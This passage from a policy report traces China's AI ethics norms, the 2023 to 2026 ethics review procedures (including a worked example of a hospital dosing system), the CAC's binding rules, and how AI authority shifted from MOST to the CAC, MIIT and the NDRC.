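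The full Chinese text describes the duties in more detail. Developers should review their own work, avoid unethical research, and make systems verifiable and predictable. Suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI, offer an easy way to opt out, prepare for emergencies, and be ready to help others intervene in a system. Users should report security flaws and gaps in regulation. Officials who manage AI should define the limits of their powers and not use those powers to harm people's rights. Including duties for officials is unusual in a document that many readers would take to be about companies.

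The norms took effect immediately, and the Governance Committee is responsible for interpreting them and guiding their use. Companies, universities and government bodies "may" write more detailed versions. CSET points out that the committee did not specify how the norms would be enforced or any punishment for breaking them. A user whose supplier hid the opt-out button could cite the norms in a complaint, but the complaint would need a basis in some other law to succeed.

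### Standards for safety and ethics

Between these two texts, in August 2020, MOST joined the national standards body, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT in issuing a guide to developing technical standards for AI, available in English as CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2021). The agencies wanted preparatory work on more than 20 key standards by 2021 and a first full system by 2023. Six of the guide's 63 areas concern security and privacy, including the reliability of models and methods for testing them. Only one concerns ethics, with medicine, transport and emergency rescue as priorities.

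MIIT, the CAC and the standards body replaced the guide in July 2024. SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standards, does not list MOST among the issuers of the new version.

### From advice to procedure

The push for ethics review came from higher up and covered all of science. In March 2022, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy on research ethics, translated in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). They made the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission responsible for guiding the system and gave MOST the commission's daily secretariat work. That work was much like the Office's role under the Plan, but it covered a different subject and served a different committee.

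The two offices also listed punishments. Authorities can order a researcher to stop, take back funding, withdraw honours, cancel professional certificates and temporarily bar the person from state-funded research. Officials and Party members face separate discipline. Zeng Yi welcomed the policy in an article for China Science Daily, but *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology* (Zeng, 2022) said implementation would be "crucial" to what kind of science China developed.

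In October 2023, MOST and nine other bodies, including the science committee of the Central Military Commission, published trial measures setting out the review procedure, which took effect on 1 December. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), an institution working on AI must have an ethics committee if its research touches sensitive areas. For the riskiest work, outside experts must also check the committee's opinion.

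The list of work that needs outside experts includes three kinds of AI:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

Concordia AI says the last item could be very broad, and notes that few other Chinese rules require review during research and development. Most apply once a company has a service to offer.

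In December 2023, MOST's supervision department issued the *Guidelines for Responsible Research Conduct (2023)*, which address a narrower problem, scientists' own use of generative AI. Under the guidelines, scientists should not use it to write grant applications directly or list it as an author, and they should label the content it produces. These rules protect honesty in research and have little to do with the safety of AI systems.

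### One project under review

Suppose a hospital wants to develop a system that sets drug doses in intensive care without waiting for a doctor. This is a highly autonomous decision system with risks to health, so it needs outside review. The project would go through five steps under the 2023 measures and the AI rules China added in 2026.

1. The team assesses the risks and applies to the hospital's ethics committee. It describes the algorithm, the sources of data, the tests, the intended patients and an emergency plan.
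2. The committee meets. It must have at least seven members, including specialists in AI, ethics and law and some people from outside the hospital. At least five must attend, and two-thirds of those present must approve, which means four votes out of five. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.
3. If the committee approves, the hospital applies for expert review. A hospital that belongs directly to a central government body applies to the ministry concerned, and others apply to the province. The authority assembles at least five leading experts in the field, plus specialists in ethics and law. No member of the hospital's committee may take part. The panel has 30 days.
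4. The hospital's committee makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion.
5. While the work continues, the committee reviews it at least every six months, compared with every twelve for ordinary projects. It can suspend or stop the project, and a major change in risk means a new review.

The two reviews together should take about two months, or longer if the committee extends its deadline. The outside panel judges whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, so it relies heavily on the file the hospital prepared. The panel must also consider "the actual situation of China's S&T development", which could make it harder to block a project the government wants.

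The first committee is the procedure's weak point because the hospital appoints it, pays for it and stands to gain from the project. The measures require the hospital to let the committee work independently, and the outside members help, but a team that underestimates its project's risks might never reach the second step.

### The rules of 2026

On 3 April 2026, MIIT and nine other agencies issued a version of the procedure that applies only to AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an unofficial translation, describes a system that combines oversight with services. Local authorities and ministries can set up centres that train staff, give advice and review projects for institutions without a suitable committee. A centre may also carry out the expert review, but not for a project it reviewed in the first round.

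The reviewers now have criteria written for AI. They ask whether users can control and intervene in a system, whether it can cope with extreme situations, and whether logs record enough to trace what happened. They also check for "algorithmic exploitation", a term Geopolitechs connects with the treatment of delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. In an emergency, the committee must normally decide within 72 hours.

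Under one large exception, a project may skip the outside experts if it already needs registration or approval under the rules for generative AI, deepfakes or recommendation algorithms, and if those rules also cover ethics. A public chatbot could therefore avoid the second review, even though it can influence public opinion. The exception avoids duplicate reviews, but it leaves the ethics of some of the most widely used systems to regulators who have mostly focused on content and data security.

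MIIT leads on AI ethics under these rules and interprets them, while MOST coordinates research ethics in general. Ministries and provinces supervise institutions in their own areas and punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. In August an MIIT vice minister said that several cities were being organised to carry out reviews and services (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*).

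MOST still writes its own guidelines. On 30 November 2026 it issued ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots, nine years after the Plan had named service robots as a priority for safety rules. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), a robot must carry a clear marker and must not pass for a human. Under the guidelines, developers should build in ways for people to take over, pause or shut down the machine, advice that closely resembles the right to halt an AI system in the 2021 norms. Robots for children, the elderly and people with disabilities should not manipulate their users emotionally or make them too dependent.

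### How much force the texts have

| Text | Issuer | Who enforces it | Penalties | Governance Committee's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, 2019 | Governance Committee | Nobody named | None | Author |
| Ethical Norms, 2021 | Governance Committee | Nobody named | None | Author and interpreter |
| Opinions, 2022 | Party and State Council offices | Institutions, ministries, local authorities | Lost funding, honours or access to grants | None named |
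| Review measures, 2023 | MOST and nine other bodies | Institutions, ministries, local authorities | Under other laws and rules | None named |
| AI review measures, 2026 | MIIT and nine other agencies | Institutions, ministries, provinces | Under other laws | None named |
| Robot guidelines, 2026 | MOST | None reported | None reported | None reported |

One view is that the committee's texts laid the groundwork for China's later AI safety rules. The wording gives this some support. Five of the seven principles in the 2026 AI measures, from human well-being to openness, match the 2022 opinions almost word for word. The other two, on privacy and security and on "controllable and trustworthy" AI, match two of the six headings in the committee's 2021 norms. The committee also asked developers to strengthen ethics review two years before the 2023 measures required it.

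The influence was probably limited to vocabulary and priorities. The agencies behind the 2026 measures cite the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures as their basis, but neither of the committee's texts. Privacy and control also appear in AI principles around the world, so the drafters could have found these ideas elsewhere. The procedure, with its consent forms and rules on laboratory animals, comes from medical and biological research.

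The opposite view, that these were statements without force, fits the years up to 2021 well. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, called MOST's approach the lightest of three in the Chinese government because it relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. He thought it was out of step with a government that was intervening more and more in technology. But he also noted that the CAC's three-year plan for regulating algorithms mentioned company ethics committees, which he thought MOST had probably requested. His article came out two months before the opinions introduced punishments, so his assessment does not cover the later rules. Those rules have legal force, although the institution that wants to carry out a project is usually the first to judge it.

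The texts show only what the authorities wanted, and it is much harder to establish whether institutions obey them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) found little transparency about companies' internal safety practices, and CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) said it was unclear how far companies would follow China's safety standards for generative AI. The government may have evidence on compliance, because institutions must register their ethics committees and listed AI projects on a national platform and report on them every year. Figures from that platform on how many projects reviewers had changed, rejected or stopped would help show whether the system works.

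## How authority moved to other bodies and how outsiders judge the Office

After 2019, other agencies took over much of the work that the Plan had seemed to give to MOST and its Office. The CAC wrote the binding rules on algorithms, a new Party commission took charge of science policy, and the NDRC began coordinating the main programme for spreading AI through the economy. MOST kept the bulk of its research role and some part in ethics and diplomacy, but the Office now rarely appears in the public record.

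### Why the CAC wrote the binding rules

The CAC controls what people in China can publish and read online. It is also the office of a Party cybersecurity commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so it has political weight that a coordinating office in a science ministry lacks.

China's first binding AI rules grew out of worries about online content. In 2017 the Party turned against Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose each reader's stories, because the app weakened the Party's control over the public agenda. Face-swapping videos then raised concerns about deepfakes. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes how the bureaucracy turned both worries into rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) alone issued the drafts of both sets of rules.

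The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms let users switch recommendations off and require platforms to adjust their lists of hot topics to suit official priorities. Companies must also register any algorithm that can sway public opinion, describe its training data and assess its security. The 2022 rules cover text, images, sound or video that AI has generated or altered ("deep synthesis"), and require labels on content that might mislead people.

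The CAC and its partners signed the second set of rules, written for deepfakes, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials soon decided that these rules did not suit chatbots, and in April 2023 the CAC published a new draft. The draft required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could guarantee. Scholars and companies debated it in public, and the final version that July was much less strict.

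Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls this process a "policy funnel". A problem appears in the real world, Party ideology frames it, academics, journalists and companies debate solutions, and the bureaucracy turns some of these into rules. Ideas often move back and forth between these stages. Sociologists had studied how algorithms endangered food delivery workers, a 2020 magazine article about the problem caused an outcry, and within a year the CAC had added protections for these workers to its draft. Xi set the general direction but doesn't appear to have shaped the details.

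In the last stage, the CAC gets the Party's Central Committee to take up an issue, writes the draft, and brings in other ministries to sign the final text. It often uses experts from think tanks attached to MIIT or MOST. People close to MOST could therefore influence a rule the ministry never signed. Sheehan names Xue Lan, who chaired the Governance Committee, as one of the notable scholars in these debates.

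| Binding rules | Final text | Agencies that signed | MOST signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, market regulator | No |
| Deep synthesis | November 2022 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security | No |
| Generative AI services | July 2023 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, MOST, Ministry of Education, Ministry of Public Security, broadcasting regulator | Yes |
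| Labels for AI-generated content | March 2025 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, broadcasting regulator | No |

Just before the final generative AI rules came out, Sheehan judged that MOST had taken "a back seat" on the first two sets of rules because its main business is research. He thought its profile might rise once regulators turned to how companies train models. The generative AI rules cover training, and MOST signed them. It did not sign the labelling rules two years later, which again dealt with online content. The ministry's involvement seems to depend on what the rules cover, and it has not risen steadily.

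Sheehan also doubted that the CAC could keep its leading role as regulation spread to cars, finance and advanced research. He expected a draft of a general AI law in late 2023 or 2024, which would have given the State Council and the legislature more influence. But the State Council left the law out of its legislative plan for 2025, and AI was still regulated mainly through the CAC's separate rules.

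### What MOST lost in 2023

In March 2023 the Party and the government reorganised a large part of the central bureaucracy. According to NPC Observer (2023), a site that follows China's legislature, lawmakers approved the government part of the reform on 10 March, and the authorities released the full plan, including the new Party bodies, on 16 March.

The government half made MOST smaller. The official text, which People's Daily carried, moves the following work elsewhere.

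| Work that left MOST | New home |
|---|---|
| Planning for high-tech industry; guidance of high-tech zones and science parks | MIIT |
| Science policy for social development | NDRC, environment ministry, National Health Commission and others |
| Science policy for farming and the countryside | Agriculture ministry |
| Recruitment of foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |
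| Four centres for research and technology programmes | Agriculture ministry (one), National Health Commission (one), National Natural Science Foundation (two) |

MOST kept responsibility for basic research, national laboratories, the major science projects, technology transfer, research integrity and international cooperation. It also continued to manage the Natural Science Foundation, so two of the four centres remained indirectly under its management.

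The first row matters most for AI. A city that wanted one of MOST's AI pilot zones normally needed a national high-tech zone, and MIIT now guides the high-tech zones. Planning for high-tech industry also covers much of what the Plan set out to do. The transfer may help explain why MIIT rather than MOST led the AI ethics measures of April 2026. It does not explain why MOST stopped naming pilot zones, since MOST had nearly finished naming them by the end of 2021.

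Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, write that the reorganization was meant to turn MOST into an agency for strategy and coordination. MOST would no longer both run research projects and judge them, a principle Chinese officials call "separating athletes from referees". The government had announced the same aim in 2018 but did not achieve it.

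### The Central Science and Technology Commission

The Party half of the reform created the Central Science and Technology Commission. According to CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, the commission considers the main strategies, plans and policies for science, and resolves major issues that divide agencies. It chooses national strategic tasks and major research projects, decides how to arrange the national laboratories, and coordinates civilian research with military research. MOST serves as the commission's office.

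The reform abolished four leading groups to make room for the commission, including the group for science and technology reform and innovation, which the Plan had put at the top of its chain of command. The Office thus lost the body to which it could formally refer disputes. The provisions on the commission and on MOST do not mention the Office or give it a new superior. The commission probably took over the leading group's role as its superior, and the MOST officials who once prepared papers for the leading group may now prepare them for the commission.

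The new commission has more power than the old leading groups. Naughton and colleagues explain that leading groups mostly coordinated, while the commission can make policy and issue documents in its own name. It also belongs to the Party, so ministries and the State Council itself have to adjust to its decisions. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, for which MOST does the secretariat work, also moved under the new commission.

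Outsiders disagreed about what this meant for the ministry. CSET described a "weakened" MOST. Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* expected a "leaner but more powerful" institution focused on research and development. Naughton and colleagues came closer to the second view. They expected MOST to lose money and staff but gain influence by running the office of a body they thought Xi would chair.

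In AI policy, "weakened" has so far been the more accurate description. MIIT gained the industrial work, and the NDRC received the largest new AI programme. MOST may well have become stronger in choosing secret or strategic research projects, as the other two accounts would predict, but the commission publishes too little for outsiders to check.

### "AI+" and the rise of the NDRC

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, the most important general AI policy since the Plan. They cover six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. New intelligent devices and AI agents are to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China is to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The State Council told the NDRC to coordinate the work.

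MOST had some claim to that job. In March 2024, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui spoke about "AI+" at a Beijing forum, in a talk recorded by the China Development Research Foundation. He described it as opening up real settings for AI and building large demonstration projects, much the same method MOST had promoted in its 2022 scenario policy. He also credited the Plan with a series of effective measures. In August 2025, the State Council adopted much of this approach but put another agency in charge.

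The opinions extend the Plan more than they replace it. The State Council has not announced a repeal, and the Plan's final targets are still set for 2030. But the Plan measured success by the size of the AI industry and by how China's technology compared with the world's best, while the State Council now measures it by how many people and firms use AI.

In practice, ministries now use "AI+" as the reference point for their own policies. The Ministry of Education followed the Plan in 2018, but according to the ministry's notice, its April 2026 "AI + education" plan is based on the "AI+" opinions and a national strategy for education. The ministry issued that plan with MOST, the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC that the 2023 reform created.

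MOST was probably not one of the eight bodies that issued the "AI + manufacturing" policy in January 2026. Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026) names three of them: MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC. MOST runs that newspaper, so its reporters would probably have mentioned the ministry if it had signed. The ministry's likely absence is surprising because the policy aims for a secure supply of key AI technologies by 2027, a goal that involves a lot of research.

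In a November 2026 report by the state broadcaster CCTV, the NDRC said it would first direct AI at dangerous, dirty and exhausting work, such as mining, work at height and disaster relief. It would also continue to build national bases where companies can use shared computing power, models and data to test AI for manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine before wider use. These bases serve some of the purposes that MOST once planned for its platforms and pilot zones. The NDRC also promised to improve the rules for governing AI and to respond to its effects on society.

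International policy has also moved to other bodies. In 2019, the Office's Governance Committee presented China's AI ethics to the world. In July 2026, the NDRC and other departments issued a plan for cooperation on AI at a conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists ethics and governance among the plan's eight areas. MIIT guided an international action plan on AI ethics the same month. It is unclear how the two plans fit together.

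### What MOST kept

The best-known sign that MOST still mattered came in November 2023, when Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Wu Zhaohui led the Chinese delegation (CSIS, *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*), and China signed the summit's declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Wu, a computer scientist and former university president, had told a Beijing conference that summer that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution" and change work, production and business.

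Sending Wu eight months after the reform suggests that Beijing regarded advanced AI as a scientific subject on which MOST could represent the country. He may not have had much say over the position he presented, because a Chinese delegate at such a meeting normally works from a line that several agencies have agreed on. There is no sign that he went on behalf of the Office.

Yin Hejun replaced Wang Zhigang as minister about a week before the summit, after the ministry had lost its industrial work. His public statements are weak evidence of MOST's authority, because any science minister would talk about AI. The policies MOST signs and its funding are better evidence. It signed the generative AI rules and the education plan, and in November 2026 it issued its own ethics guidelines for robot research. On this record, MOST still has a role in AI policy, mostly where research is involved, but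 it does not lead the whole effort.

### The Office's present status

The last public acts that can be credited to the Office by name and date are its work conference and the creation of the Governance Committee, both in early 2019. In the pilot zone guidelines of August 2019, MOST only promised to use the Office.

By 2022 other parts of MOST were explaining its AI policy to the public. The officials Xinhua interviewed about the scenario policy that August included Zhao Zhiyun, head of the ministry's research centre for new-generation AI, and Xing Huaibin, a deputy director of its strategic planning department. Xinhua introduced both by these posts, not as representatives of the Office. They may still have worked with the Office, since a secretariat usually borrows staff from other departments.

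The OECD's database of AI policies has an entry for the Office, which confirms that the Office existed but not that it still meets. There is no known announcement of its closure, but Chinese coordinating bodies often stop operating without one, and they can also meet for years without publicity. Public sources therefore cannot establish whether the Office is active, dormant or dissolved.

### A Sputnik moment?

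Many people abroad first heard of the Plan as part of a race to lead the world in AI. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee called the victories of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. He compared the Plan to President Kennedy's call to land on the moon. In this reading, AlphaGo's victories prompted the Chinese state to direct the whole country towards leading the world in AI.

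The dates partly support the story that AlphaGo prompted the Plan. AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Chinese academicians proposed a national AI programme four months later. Its victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 came too late to start the process, though it may have helped the Plan win attention. The academicians also had scientists' usual reason for proposing a research programme, which was to fund their fields.

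Translation made the race sound more certain, because "primary" is only one reading of the Chinese, and summaries often went further. Even New America, whose essay criticised the hype, described the Plan in a table as a roadmap for China to "dominate" AI globally by 2030. That description left out the Plan's frank list of weaknesses and its sections on law and ethics.

In their New America essay, Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich thought the state was "riding a wave" that private companies had started. They called reports that China had overtaken the United States "unfounded". China had fewer than a dozen universities with advanced AI programmes, while the United States had many dozens, and China's one notable maker of graphics chips was at least ten years behind. But private money was plentiful. By one estimate, Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI companies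 in 2017, compared with 38 percent for American ones.

Later events mostly support their view of the role of companies. DeepSeek, whose models did more than any others to change foreign opinion of Chinese AI in early 2025, grew out of a private investment fund and was never one of MOST's platform companies. But the state also trained many of the researchers, bought a great deal of face-recognition technology and decided which chatbots the public could use. The "wave" therefore describes where the products came from well, but is less accurate about the conditions in which companies sold them.

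Triolo and Goodrich were even more accurate about the balance between ministries. They wrote that MOST had the "nominal lead" but that the NDRC and other bodies were "equally influential". Seven years later, the State Council gave the NDRC formal leadership of "AI+". However, they underrated the CAC's influence over industry, because its power to keep a chatbot off the market turned out to be considerable.

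### Judgements of the safety record

Sheehan thinks the CAC's AI rules aim first to control information but also make a real effort to deal with harm to workers and consumers. Foreign commentators have often dismissed China's AI rules as censorship or as empty paper, and he thinks both views miss much of the content. Leading the world in AI regulation was at most a "nice-to-have" for Beijing. This fits the order of events, because a government trying to impress foreigners would be unlikely to have started with recommendation algorithms.

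It is unclear whether the rules make AI safer. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their registered algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the technology that the companies had to explain it with metaphors. The officials have probably learned more since then, and they reused the registry for generative AI. But its design was better suited to controlling public opinion than to finding dangerous abilities in a model. Concordia AI later found that Chinese companies reveal little about their internal safety practices, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rules have changed those practices.

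The Office is responsible for little of this record. Its Governance Committee called for human control of AI before most regulators did, but the registry, the security assessments and the power to refuse a service all came from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

### How outsiders know what they know

Sheehan calls his method "reverse engineering". He breaks a finished rule into terms and requirements, then searches for where each first appeared in state newspapers, academic work or company papers. He also draws on conversations with people involved in Chinese policy. The method suits the CAC's rules, because their wording is distinctive and people argued about them in public. It works poorly for studying the Office, because a secretariat mainly produces meetings, drafts and compromises, which leave few traces in a published text.

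The new commission is even harder to study. Naughton and colleagues had to predict its membership from that of similar bodies, and by mid-June 2023 they had found no public activity. They expected Xi to chair it, with Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, as his deputy, but state media later identified Ding as the head. If specialists can be wrong about who leads the most powerful science body in China, estimates of how much one office influenced fifteen ministries should have a wide margin of error. The minutes and drafts that could help researchers narrow it remain closed.
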